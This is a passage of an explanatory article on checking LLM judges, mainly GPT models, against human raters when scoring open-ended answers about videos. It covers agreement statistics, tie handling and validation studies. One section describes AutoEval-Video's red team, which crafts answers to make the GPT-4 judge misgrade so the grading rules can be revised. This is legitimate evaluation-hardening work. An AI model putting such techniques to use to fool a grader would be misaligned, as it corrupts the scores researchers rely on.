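# Agreement between GPT judges and human raters on open-ended video answers

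## What is a GPT judge of video answers, and why check it against people?

In open-ended video question answering, a model answers a question about a video in its own words. The question may ask for a single fact, such as a player's shirt number, or for a full account of everything that happens. To compare two models, researchers must score thousands of such answers, and since 2023 they have usually left the scoring to another language model. A GPT judge is one of OpenAI's GPT language models, prompted to score another model's answers. The word "judge" alone also covers other language models in the same role. Human raters score the same answers so that researchers can check the judge's scores.

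### Why exact matching fails

In a typical test set, every question has a reference answer that researchers treat as correct. When models replied with one word from a fixed vocabulary, a computer could check for an exact match with the reference, but this stops working once models write sentences. Suppose the question is which player's head a man tapped, and the reference answer is "Number 8". The reply "He taps the player in the number 8 shirt" is right, but an exact match marks it wrong. A looser rule that accepts any reply containing an 8 would accept this one, but it would also accept the wrong answer "It was number 9, standing next to number 8".

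The number 8 question calls for a short answer, a word or phrase that states one fact. Even if a model puts that fact in a full sentence, there is only one thing to get right. A descriptive answer is one or more sentences long and makes several claims about the video, some of which may be true and others false. A fixed string can't serve as the answer key for a description, because two accurate descriptions of the same clip may have almost no phrases in common.

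### The Video-ChatGPT protocol

*Video-ChatGPT* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023) introduced the evaluation procedure that many later papers copied. Its main contribution was a model for conversations about videos, which joins an image encoder to a language model. The team also built an evaluation pipeline around GPT-3.5 to compare the model with its rivals. The pipeline has one form for existing question-answer datasets and another for longer generated text.

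The first form applies to datasets such as MSVD-QA and ActivityNet-QA. After the video model answers each question, a script sends GPT-3.5 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. *Track 1*, the page of a challenge on long-term video question answering, reproduces the instructions, which cast the judge as a chatbot that evaluates correctness. The judge must decide whether the two answers "match meaningfully", accepting synonyms and paraphrases. It must return a yes or no and a whole number from 0 to 5, where 5 is the closest match, without an explanation. The video model's accuracy is the share of yes verdicts, and its score is the mean of the numbers.

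A model's accuracy can differ between two datasets while its mean score stays the same. Maaz and colleagues report that Video-ChatGPT had an accuracy of 49.3% on MSRVTT-QA and 35.2% on ActivityNet-QA, but a mean score of 2.8 on both. Even if every accepted answer on ActivityNet-QA had earned the full 5 points, the rejected answers would have needed an average of about 1.6 points to bring the mean up to 2.8. GPT-3.5 therefore gave a good deal of partial credit to answers it had marked as wrong.

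The second form uses only scores, with no yes-or-no verdict. *Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Video-based Conversational Models*, a walkthrough from MBZUAI, the university where the model originated, describes a test set of 500 samples. The videos come from ActivityNet-200, a collection of clips of human activities, and human annotators supplied dense descriptions and question-answer pairs. GPT-3.5 scores the answers on five dimensions, evaluating each one separately. Correctness, detail and context share one set of questions, while temporal understanding and consistency each have their own. For each dimension, the table gives the scores that Maaz and colleagues published for their model and for its closest rival on that dimension.

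| Dimension | What the judge has to assess | Video-ChatGPT | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of information | Whether the answer is accurate and free of misinformation | 2.40 | 2.23 (Video Chat) |
| Detail orientation | Whether the answer covers all major points, and does so in specific terms | 2.52 | 2.50 (Video Chat) |
| Contextual understanding | Whether the answer fits the overall context of the video | 2.62 | 2.53 (Video Chat) |
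| Temporal understanding | Whether the answer gives events in the right order | 1.98 | 1.98 (LLaMA Adapter) |
| Consistency | Whether the model's answers hold together across similar questions or across sections of the video | 2.37 | 2.24 (Video Chat) |

Each number is a holistic score, which rates a whole answer on one dimension. The margins between models are small. On detail orientation, the first model leads the second by 0.02 points, so even a slight bias in the judge towards one model's style could reverse their order.

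*∞-Video* (2025), which extends short-video models to long videos, prints the prompts for three of the five dimensions. Under the detail orientation prompt, the judge checks that the answer covers all major points from the video and that its details are specific to this video, again treating paraphrases as matches. It then gives a single whole number from 0 to 5 for completeness and specificity together. Under the temporal prompt, which *Score2Instruct* (2025) reproduces, a paraphrase counts as a match only if it keeps the events in the same order.

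Maaz and colleagues, like MBZUAI, describe a scale from 1 to 5, whereas the prompts in later papers set a range from 0 to 5. A score of 2.5 is the midpoint of the second scale but below the midpoint of the first. The prompts also specify an integer but give 4.8 as an example reply. Neither inconsistency necessarily changes the ranking of models, but both make a given score harder to interpret.

### One answer, scored

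*MEDA* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reducing the memory that models need for long inputs, includes a real benchmark item that shows what the judge has to work with. The question asks for a detailed description of a video. In the reference answer, a fluffy dog stands on a sidewalk with a child behind it, then walks off while the child follows on a scooter. The dog wags its tail, the pavement is clean, trees and bushes stand in the background, and no other people or animals appear. The scene is also described as heartwarming, which is a matter of taste.

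One of the model answers that Wan and colleagues print is much shorter. It describes a dog walking on a sidewalk, a child on a scooter keeping pace close behind, and trees and greenery, with nobody else in view. A judge might give this answer 5 for correctness and 3 for detail orientation. These scores are invented, but the reasoning behind them follows the prompts. Nothing in the answer conflicts with the reference, so correctness is high. The answer omits the wagging tail and the clean pavement, so the score for detail is lower. A second judge could reasonably consider the pavement too trivial to count and give a 4 for detail.

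Now suppose the model had added a sentence about the child's red helmet, which the reference does not mention. If the child in the video wears one, the sentence is a correct detail that the annotator left out. Otherwise, it is a hallucination, a statement that the video does not support. The judge cannot tell which it is, because it receives the same text in both cases. It could more easily catch a sentence about a cat crossing the path, because the reference rules out other animals.

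The difficulty arises because this protocol uses a text-only judge, which reads the question, the reference answer and the scored answer but does not see the video. A video-viewing judge also receives the video or frames from it. The prompts are worded as if the text-only judge could see the video too. In the version that *∞-Video* prints, the correctness prompt requires an answer to "align with the video content", and the contextual prompt requires it to capture the video's main themes and sentiments. A text-only judge can apply these criteria only through the reference answer, so its scores depend on how completely that answer describes the video. This hardly matters for the player's shirt number, since the reference contains the one fact in question, but it matters more for a whole scene, because any description of one leaves something out.

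None of the five dimensions measures hallucination directly. Correctness of information comes closest, but it gives the whole answer a single score, which does not show how many statements are unsupported or which ones.

### Whether anyone checked the judge

Maaz and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-3.5's scores with human ratings of the same answers, although two of their experiments could be mistaken for such a comparison.

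They present the first as a way to ensure that their automatic evaluation is consistent with human assessment. They drew 50 videos at random and ran a blind test on question-answer pairs, some from human annotators and some from a semi-automatic pipeline they had used to produce training data. Guesses about the source of the pairs were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is evidence about the quality of the pairs but not about the judge, because the test did not involve human scores for any video model's answers.

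In the second experiment, they replaced GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-1.5, an open-source language model, and found a similar trend across three video models. This result is useful for their purpose, which was to let others repeat the evaluation without paying for access to GPT-3.5. But two language models can share a bias, and Video-ChatGPT's own language component also comes from the Vicuna family, so agreement between the two judges doesn't show that either agrees with people.

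The missing check matters more because the protocol has spread beyond one paper. *∞-Video* used GPT-3.5 in the same way on MovieChat-1K, whose videos average about eight minutes. *CogStream* (2025), a benchmark for questions about streaming video, has separate judge prompts for information accuracy, detail completeness, context awareness and temporal precision. These criteria closely resemble four of the original five dimensions. Its scale is longer and includes a 7–8 band for answers that omit only minor details.

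Another descendant is the Video Thinking Test, introduced in *Towards Video Thinking Test* (Zhang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) and built from 1,000 short YouTube videos. Each video has one main open-ended question and four variants that test whether a model sticks to its answer. The supplement prints the judge's prompt, credits Video-ChatGPT for it, and counts a score of 3 or more as correct, but the main text requires a score above 3. Since the judge gives whole numbers, the two rules differ only for answers that score exactly 3. If one answer in ten did so, a model's accuracy would differ by ten percentage points between the two rules. The judge is Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model, not a GPT model.

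Zhang and colleagues carefully checked the questions and reference answers, and dropped any item on which three annotators could not agree. They then used Qwen2.5-72B to score the replies to the open-ended questions. On the main questions, people scored 84.3% and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 36.6%. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but they could more easily explain the differences among the open-source models, several of which scored within one or two points of each other.

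### What a check against people can settle

Users of the protocol have noticed some of its weaknesses. *∞-Video* reports that accuracy and score rise and then dip slightly as one setting of the model changes, and attributes part of this pattern to variability in ChatGPT's outputs. Running the judge repeatedly would show how large that variability is, but not whether the average result is right.

In the same paper, VideoChat2, the newer of the two base models and the one with more training data, did worse with the long-memory extension than the older Video LLaMA, at least on the best accuracy each achieved. *∞-Video* suggests that Video LLaMA learned from descriptions several sentences long, and that the extra context in its answers makes a correct prediction more likely, whereas VideoChat2 learned to give brief answers. That may be so, but GPT-3.5 may also be more lenient with long answers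 because they give it more text in which to find a match. The judge's scores fit both explanations. To decide between them, human raters would have to score the same answers, preferably with the video in front of them, and researchers would have to calculate how closely those scores agree with the judge's.

Checking the judge against people matters most for claims about hallucination. Preference alignment trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that its answers become more like the better ones. Papers that apply it to video models cite higher GPT scores as evidence that the trained models hallucinate less. If the judge misses invented details, or gives higher scores to a style that the training happens to encourage, the scores can rise even though the models hallucinate as much as before.

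## How is agreement between a judge and human raters calculated?

Several statistics can summarize in one number how closely a judge's scores match human raters' scores on the same answers, and the result can depend heavily on which statistic is used. For example, the same four pairs of scores can show no exact agreement but a perfect correlation.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the human rater give the same verdict. It is high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. If a person accepts 92 answers out of 100, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with that person on 92% of them.

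Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall rates of yes and no verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, negative when it is below chance, and 0 when it equals chance, as it does for the judge that accepts everything.

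Two invented samples of 100 answers show how far the two measures can diverge.

| | Mostly correct answers | Half correct, half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 88 | 46 |
| Both say "wrong" | 4 | 46 |
| Only the judge says "correct" | 4 | 4 |
| Only the human rater says "correct" | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 85% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.84 |

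In the first sample, the judge and the human rater each mark 92 answers as correct. Chance agreement is therefore 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.85. The maximum possible agreement beyond chance is 0.15, and the two raters reach a little under half of that.

In real data too, kappa can be low despite high agreement when most verdicts are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were on the same verdict. If the agreements had been split 27 and 26 between the two verdicts, kappa would have been 0.77. One scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* combines high agreement with a negative kappa. In simulated curves from *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes visible once more than about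 60% of items belong to one category. Video benchmarks can reach that level. Video-ChatGPT's accuracy on ActivityNet-QA was 35.2%, so GPT-3.5, the judge, rejected about 65% of its answers.

The low kappa in the first sample points to a real weakness in the judge, not just an artefact of the formula. The human rater called eight answers wrong, and the judge accepted four of them. In the second sample, the judge accepted only four wrong answers out of 50. A single agreement figure doesn't show this difference, so a study should report the counts for all four combinations of human and judge verdicts.

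### Scores on a scale

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 0 against a 5. Quadratically weighted kappa makes large gaps count for more. The standard definition, which *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) sets out, is:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)² / (L − 1)²

O_ij is the share of answers to which the human rater gives i and the judge gives j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and L is the number of points on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, L is 6, so a one-point gap has a disagreement weight of 0.04, a two-point gap 0.16 and a five-point gap 1. One five-point error counts as much as 25 one-point errors. A judge that is nearly always off by one point can still get a high value.

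Weighting does not solve the problem of lopsided data. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that this problem affects all kappa-like measures. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essay marking, scores from both people and language models clustered around their averages, so the study also reported how often two scores were within one point. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how to teach and assess academic writing, reports weighted agreement without correcting for chance. Both remedies have the same weakness as percent agreement, because if nearly every answer gets a 3 or a 4, nearly every pair of scores is within one point.

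Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from all ratings. Each disagreement counts as 1 for verdicts, while researchers often use the squared difference for scores. *TripleGrader* (2026), an annotation platform, calculates a statistic closely related to alpha when three or more people grade the same items.

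Because alpha pools all the raters, it can hide one rater's disagreement with the rest. Suppose three people agree perfectly on a balanced set of verdicts, while the judge's verdicts are no better than coin tosses. Three of the six pairs of raters are both human, so alpha for the whole group is still about 0.5. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining scientific hypotheses, avoids this by calculating alpha separately for the two human raters and for each of them with the judge.

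Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores. Pearson's coefficient, r, shows how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line:

r = cov(h, j) / (s_h s_j)

The numerator is the covariance of the human scores h and the judge's scores j, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A single extreme case can dominate the result. In an example from Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, a paper on how to evaluate automatic scores for translations, adding one point far from the others is enough to give a noisy set of scores an r of 0.99. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it reflects only the order of the answers. Kendall's τ also reflects order, but it compares answers two at a time. If C pairs are in the same order for both raters and D pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties:

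τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

None of these coefficients registers whether the judge is generous or strict overall. Mean absolute error does register the size of the gap, since it is the average distance between the two scores:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |j − h|

Suppose a human rater gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | No two scores are the same |
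| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 | Chance alone would produce a few matches |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.71 | Every gap is small compared with the spread of scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.71 | As for weighted kappa |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall | 1.00 | The order and the spacing are identical |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | Every score is one point off |

Whether this judge is good enough depends on how researchers use its scores. If it scores every model's answers one point too high, the differences between models are still correct. But Zhang and colleagues converted scores to accuracy using a cut-off at or just above 3. With either cut-off, this judge would pass some answers that a person would fail.

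Whether a study measures correlation or agreement can affect its conclusions about judges. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, found correlations between 0.40 and 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The review cautions that these correlations measure whether judges preserve the experts' ordering, not whether they assign the same labels.

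Mean absolute error does not show whether the judge scores too high or too low, so *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) also reports signed bias, the average of the judge's score minus the human score. Mean absolute error can also make a judge look better than it is when human scores vary little. If people give half the answers a 3 and the rest a 4, a judge that always returns 3 has an error of only 0.5, even though its scores do not distinguish better answers from worse ones.

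### What ties do to rank correlation

Rank correlation works best when nearly every answer has a different score, which is impossible on a short scale. Even if a rater spreads 100 answers as evenly as possible, about 16% of all pairs tie on a scale with six values, and 24% tie on a scale with four. Actual scores bunch together much more. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found that a translation metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score gave tied scores to between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the languages.

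The usual version of Kendall's coefficient, τ_b, adjusts for ties in its denominator:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_j))

T_h counts the pairs that tie only in the human scores, and T_j the pairs that tie only in the judge's. The formula gives the judge no credit for ties that also appear in the human scores. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six items that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic scorer returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, swapping only the best two. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, giving different scores to four items that people consider equally bad. Kendall's τ_b is 0.78 for the first scorer and 0.77 for the second. Spearman's ρ, which gives tied items their average rank, separates them somewhat better, at 0.92 and 0.85.

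Deutsch and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the share of all pairs that the scorer puts in the right order or correctly ties. On this measure, the first scorer gets 93% and the second gets 60%. Researchers can also break ties at random, as *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) did with its judges' scores, but this introduces an order that the judge never gave.

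Ties can also make a judge look better than it is. Many studies calculate a correlation for each question and then average the results. If the judge gives every model the same score on a question, the correlation for that question is undefined, and in practice researchers leave it out. The average therefore excludes the questions on which the judge could not separate the models. For this reason, one metric's average correlation rose substantially when Deutsch and colleagues rounded its scores into a few broad bands.

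### Single answers and whole models

Answer-level agreement compares scores for individual answers. System-level agreement compares each model's average score, or the ranks based on those averages. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the system-level formula as r_sys = C(X̄, Ȳ), where C is any correlation coefficient and X̄ and Ȳ are the models' average scores from people and from the automatic method. At the answer level, it calculates C across the models for each question, then averages the results. Other studies pool every answer from every model, which usually gives a different figure, so "answer-level correlation" is ambiguous unless a study states how it grouped the answers.

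Averaging can hide almost any error on individual answers. Suppose people give four answers from model A the scores 5, 1, 5 and 1, and four from model B the scores 4, 0, 4 and 0. The judge gives model A's answers 1, 5, 1 and 5, and model B's 0, 4, 0 and 4. Both sets of scores average 3 for model A and 2 for model B, so the judge and the people agree exactly at the system level, even though their scores on the eight answers have a correlation of −0.88. Real judges do not behave like this, but random errors also cancel out when a benchmark contains thousands of answers.

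Errors that favour particular models do not cancel out when scores are averaged. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users evaluate language models, compared its judge with three human raters. The human raters gave GPT models an average of 3.52 and Claude models 3.40, while the judge gave them 3.85 and 3.56. The judge scored both families higher than the humans did, but the increase was larger for GPT models, so the gap between the families grew from 0.12 to 0.29.

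Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement at both levels on the same data. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies, and had five judges vote on the same comparisons. They ranked the nine models once from the human votes and once from each judge's votes. The last column of the table is calculated from τ.

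| Judge | Answer-level kappa | System-level Kendall's τ | Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that single verdicts would agree poorly with people but that rankings would agree well, with a median τ above 0.8. The median was 0.67. The kappas are low partly because each comparison had only one user's vote, and because the sample excluded human ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. These choices do not explain the spread in the last column as easily, where answer-level kappas of about 0.2 or 0.3 came with anywhere from two to six reversals.

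Collecting more verdicts from a judge helps only if its errors are random. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models where human voters clearly preferred one model to the other. With 25 verdicts per pair, the two judges closest to the voters reliably agreed with them about which model was better on 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably agree with the voters on 16 pairs at any sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts.

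The choice of models also affects system-level figures. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search systems, notes that a larger and more varied set of systems makes a high rank correlation easier to achieve, even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. Including a few very weak video models would have the same effect, and a high correlation would then not show whether a lead of 0.02 points on detail orientation is real.

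A judge's scores can correlate very highly with human ratings across a group of models and still be far off for one of them. In *FindLink* (2026), a paper on assessing connections between scientific findings, the judge's average scores for 12 systems had a correlation of 0.958 with those of human reviewers. Yet one system received 3.48 out of 5 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the judge. Researchers introducing a new video model are usually interested in that one model, so a high correlation across the whole group gives them limited reassurance.

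*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) argues that a strong overall correlation also does not show that the same answers are hard to score for the judge and for people. This matters when researchers use individual scores, for instance to decide which of two answers a model should learn from.

### Human-human agreement as the yardstick

People also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with them should be compared with their agreement with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, three people labelled each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between two of them was 0.801. A judge that reaches 0.80 on those items agrees with the raters about as well as another person would. If two people reach only 0.40 on a task, no judge could be expected to get near 0.80 with either of them.

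A judge and a human rater have to be measured against the same standard. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* instead compares the judge's correlation with the consensus of all three raters to the average correlation between two raters. This favours the judge, because a consensus contains less random error than one person's scores. If any two raters correlate at 0.60, a fourth rater of the same quality would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.70. A judge with a correlation of 0.70 would therefore be only as good as a human rater, but would look better when compared with 0.60.

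Leaving out one person at a time solves this problem. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) correlated each of 36 participants' ratings with the average of the others' and found that a GPT-5 judge agreed with the group more closely than 29 of them did. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) makes this a formal test. For each answer, it compares how well the judge and the omitted person match the remaining raters. The judge beats that person if it matches them at least as well on enough answers, after a small allowance for its lower cost, and it passes if it beats at least half of the raters. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one language model passed with at least one prompt.

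Calderon and colleagues require the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, if human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Across 20 datasets and 18 language models, judges passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each judge.

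Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. Their one video dataset, which records preferences among generated clips, had a human alpha of 0.04, so passing the test on such data would mean very little.

Ordinary statistics can also make a judge look better than it is when people disagree. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task similar to comparing an answer with a reference. Overall, alpha was 0.70 among the five human raters and 0.72 between the human majority and the model, which suggests that the model is as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha with them was only 0.83. Human alpha on those items is 1.00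 because they were selected for full agreement, and a sixth person would probably score lower too. Still, these are the clearest items, and the model got some of them wrong. It matched people overall because they also disagreed with each other on the remaining items. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

Some answers have more than one defensible score. The short description of the dog and the scooter, for example, could earn a 3 or a 4 for detail. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that when raters must pick one option, people and language models may choose differently even if they consider the same options reasonable. Measured agreement then partly reflects how each chooses among those options. Guerdan and colleagues instead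 have raters mark every option they consider reasonable. In an experiment on toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by theirs.

### How precise the figures are

Most validation studies use small samples, so their figures need confidence intervals. A correlation of 0.77 from 100 independent answers has a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.84. Two judges with correlations of 0.72 and 0.80 on samples of that size could easily be equally good.

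Answers that share a question are not independent, because a badly worded question or an incomplete reference answer affects all of them. If the 100 answers are five models' replies to 20 questions, and all five replies to each question receive the same pair of scores, the study has only 20 independent observations and the interval widens to about 0.50 to 0.90. Real samples fall between this extreme and full independence. Researchers can estimate the interval by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

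The uncertainty in kappa depends on the balance of verdicts as well as the number of answers. In the sample of mostly correct answers, the kappa of 0.46 has an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.77, because it depends heavily on the eight answers that the human rater called wrong. In the balanced sample, the kappa of 0.84 has an interval of about 0.73 to 0.95.

### What the raters knew and saw

A precise figure can still be misleading if the study collected its human scores badly. Raters who can see the judge's verdict may go along with it, especially on difficult answers. In *Tiny Moves*, neither human rater could see the judge's labels or the other rater's, and both worked from the same prompt as the judge. If their instructions had differed, a disagreement might only have shown that the rater and the judge were doing different tasks.

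Raters who wrote the paper can be biased, because they know what result would help it and may recognise their own model's style. They also share an understanding of the criteria that outsiders lack, which can raise agreement between human raters. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* used five expert raters from its own research group. The raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* were volunteers who knew the general aims of the project but had not seen the judge's scores.

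The choice of answers can change the measured agreement. A sample with many obviously good and obviously bad answers produces a higher correlation than a sample of answers from several similar models, even with the same judge. The fairest test uses a random sample of the answers that the judge will score in practice. If few of those answers are wrong, researchers can add more wrong ones to measure how often the judge accepts them, as long as they report results for the random sample and the added answers separately.

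For video, the most important question is whether the raters watched it. Many judges are text-only. If raters are given only the same text, the comparison tests whether the judge reads text as a person does, and it can reveal faults such as rejecting a correct paraphrase, but it doesn't test whether the answer is true of the video.

A text-only judge and a human rater who sees only the same text can agree and both be wrong. For example, the reference for the dog video doesn't mention the child's red helmet, so both may treat it as invented even if the child does wear one. They can also both be wrong when the reference contains a mistake. If 10 of 100 references are wrong and the model answers those 10 questions correctly, a judge and a rater who rely on the references will reject all 10 answers, and each rejection will count as an agreement.

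No agreement statistic can detect a mistake that the judge and the human raters share, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test. Giving both the same incomplete reference text reliably produces such mistakes. Adding a second judge does not help if it is given the same text.

Raters who watch the video can catch these errors if they score the answer against what they see rather than deferring to the reference. The most informative design would have people score each answer twice, first from the text alone and then after watching the video. The gap between the judge's score and the first human score would show how well the judge evaluates the text. The change between the two human scores would show how much the reference left out or got wrong.

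## How well do judges agree with people on short answers?

When a judge only has to decide whether an answer is right on one point, it agrees with people on about 91% to 98% of answers. This range comes from four studies of video benchmarks, published between 2023 and 2026. The judge was a GPT model in two of them, a Qwen model in another, and unnamed in the fourth. What the human raters could see also varied, and in one study they saw the judge's verdict before giving their own.

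### Telling the judge what counts as right

In the earliest of the four, *AutoEval-Video*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge. They collected 327 YouTube clips, most only seconds long, and wrote one open-ended question about each. They doubted that a reference answer could cover every correct reply, so they wrote a set of rules for each question, averaging about 300 words. The rules describe the video in detail and give the key points of a correct answer. They also cover wrong replies that look right and correct replies that look wrong. GPT-4 reads the rules and the answer, writes a short analysis, and then gives a verdict. It receives only text, but the rules give it much more information about the video than a reference answer alone would.

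A second group of annotators, the red team, then looked for an answer that GPT-4 would misjudge under these rules, either by writing one themselves or by prompting a language model for one. When they succeeded, the rule writers read GPT-4's analysis to find out what had gone wrong and revised the rules. This continued until the red team could find no more misjudged answers, which took about three rounds per question. Each successful attack earned the red team a reward and reduced the rule writers' own, and both amounts rose with every round.

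For example, one of the benchmark's questions asks what the third parrot from the left did, and the sample answer is that it flew into a person's hand. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, replied that the parrot seemed to be perched on a hand and interacting with someone. If a first draft of the rules had required only a parrot and a hand, this reply would have passed. A better rule would require the answer to say that the parrot flew.

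To check the judge, Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers at random, some from models and some from people. Three experts evaluated each answer, and their joint verdict counted as correct. The experts could presumably watch the videos, since the test items included them. The researchers also tested GPT-4 with the first draft of the rules and with one general prompt for all questions, and repeated the comparison on a smaller set of answers from GPT-4V. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the experts' verdict.

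| Evaluator | Answers from models and people | Answers from GPT-4V only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the final rules | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4 with the first draft of the rules | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4 with one general prompt | 87.0 | 69.5 |
| One human expert | 97.5 | 94.9 |

In the first column, GPT-4 agreed with the joint verdict on 194 answers, and the human expert agreed with it on 195. If that expert was one of the three who formed the joint verdict, the human figure is somewhat too high, because the expert's own vote helped decide what counted as correct.

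Chen and colleagues give the size of the second set as 50, but none of its four percentages is possible if each of 50 answers was judged once. All four fit 59 answers, which would mean that GPT-4 with the final rules matched the joint verdict on 57 and the human expert matched it on 56. This difference is too small to show that GPT-4 was better than the expert. A further test checked whether GPT-4 is lenient toward answers from GPT-4V, a related model. On answers that GPT-4V had got wrong, GPT-4 was right 97.9% of the time and a human evaluator 93.6%. These percentages fit 46 and 44 answers out of 47, which is also too small a difference to show that GPT-4 was better.

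The effect of the rules is much larger. GPT-4V answered between 22% and 32% of the benchmark's questions correctly, depending on how many frames it received. A judge that rejected all of its answers would therefore have been right about 68% to 78% of the time, and GPT-4 with the general prompt did no better. Chen and colleagues explain that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes and write longer reasoning, so their wrong answers are harder to spot. The rules solved this problem, but each question cost an average of $28 to produce, including the search for a suitable clip.

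### Blind comparisons

Later benchmarks returned to a single prompt and a reference answer for each question. Two of them checked the judge against raters who did not know its verdicts.

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions about very brief events, such as how many times a volleyball player hits the ball, and 764 of them are open-ended. The judge receives the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the video or the question. It must accept paraphrases and harmless extra details, and reject an answer that misses a key point or changes a fact such as a quantity. Liu and colleagues do not identify the judge model, so their result can't count as evidence about GPT judges in particular.

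Three raters independently checked Gemini-3-Flash's answers to all 764 questions. They saw the same two texts as the judge, but not the video, the model's name or the judge's verdict. The judge agreed with them on 96.73%, 97.12% and 97.51% of answers, with kappas of 0.870, 0.883 and 0.898. Kappa is useful here because most of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would still have agreed with each rater about 85% of the time.

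Liu and colleagues also report two other accuracy measures, and together the published figures are precise enough to calculate how many answers they are based on.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Only the judge accepts | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the rater accepts | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Both reject | 639 | 643 | 646 |

These counts suggest that Liu and colleagues misdescribed one of their results. They report false positive rates of 1.07% to 2.14%, which they define as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. Under that definition, the judge would have accepted 114, 109 or 106 of the same 764 answers, depending on the rater, but a single set of verdicts can have only one total. The figures make sense if the calculation treated the judge's verdicts as the truth and tested the raters against them. In that case, the judge accepted 111 answers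 and the raters accepted 114, 109 and 106. The correct false positive rates are 1.7% to 1.8%, so the conclusion that the judge rarely accepts a wrong answer still holds.

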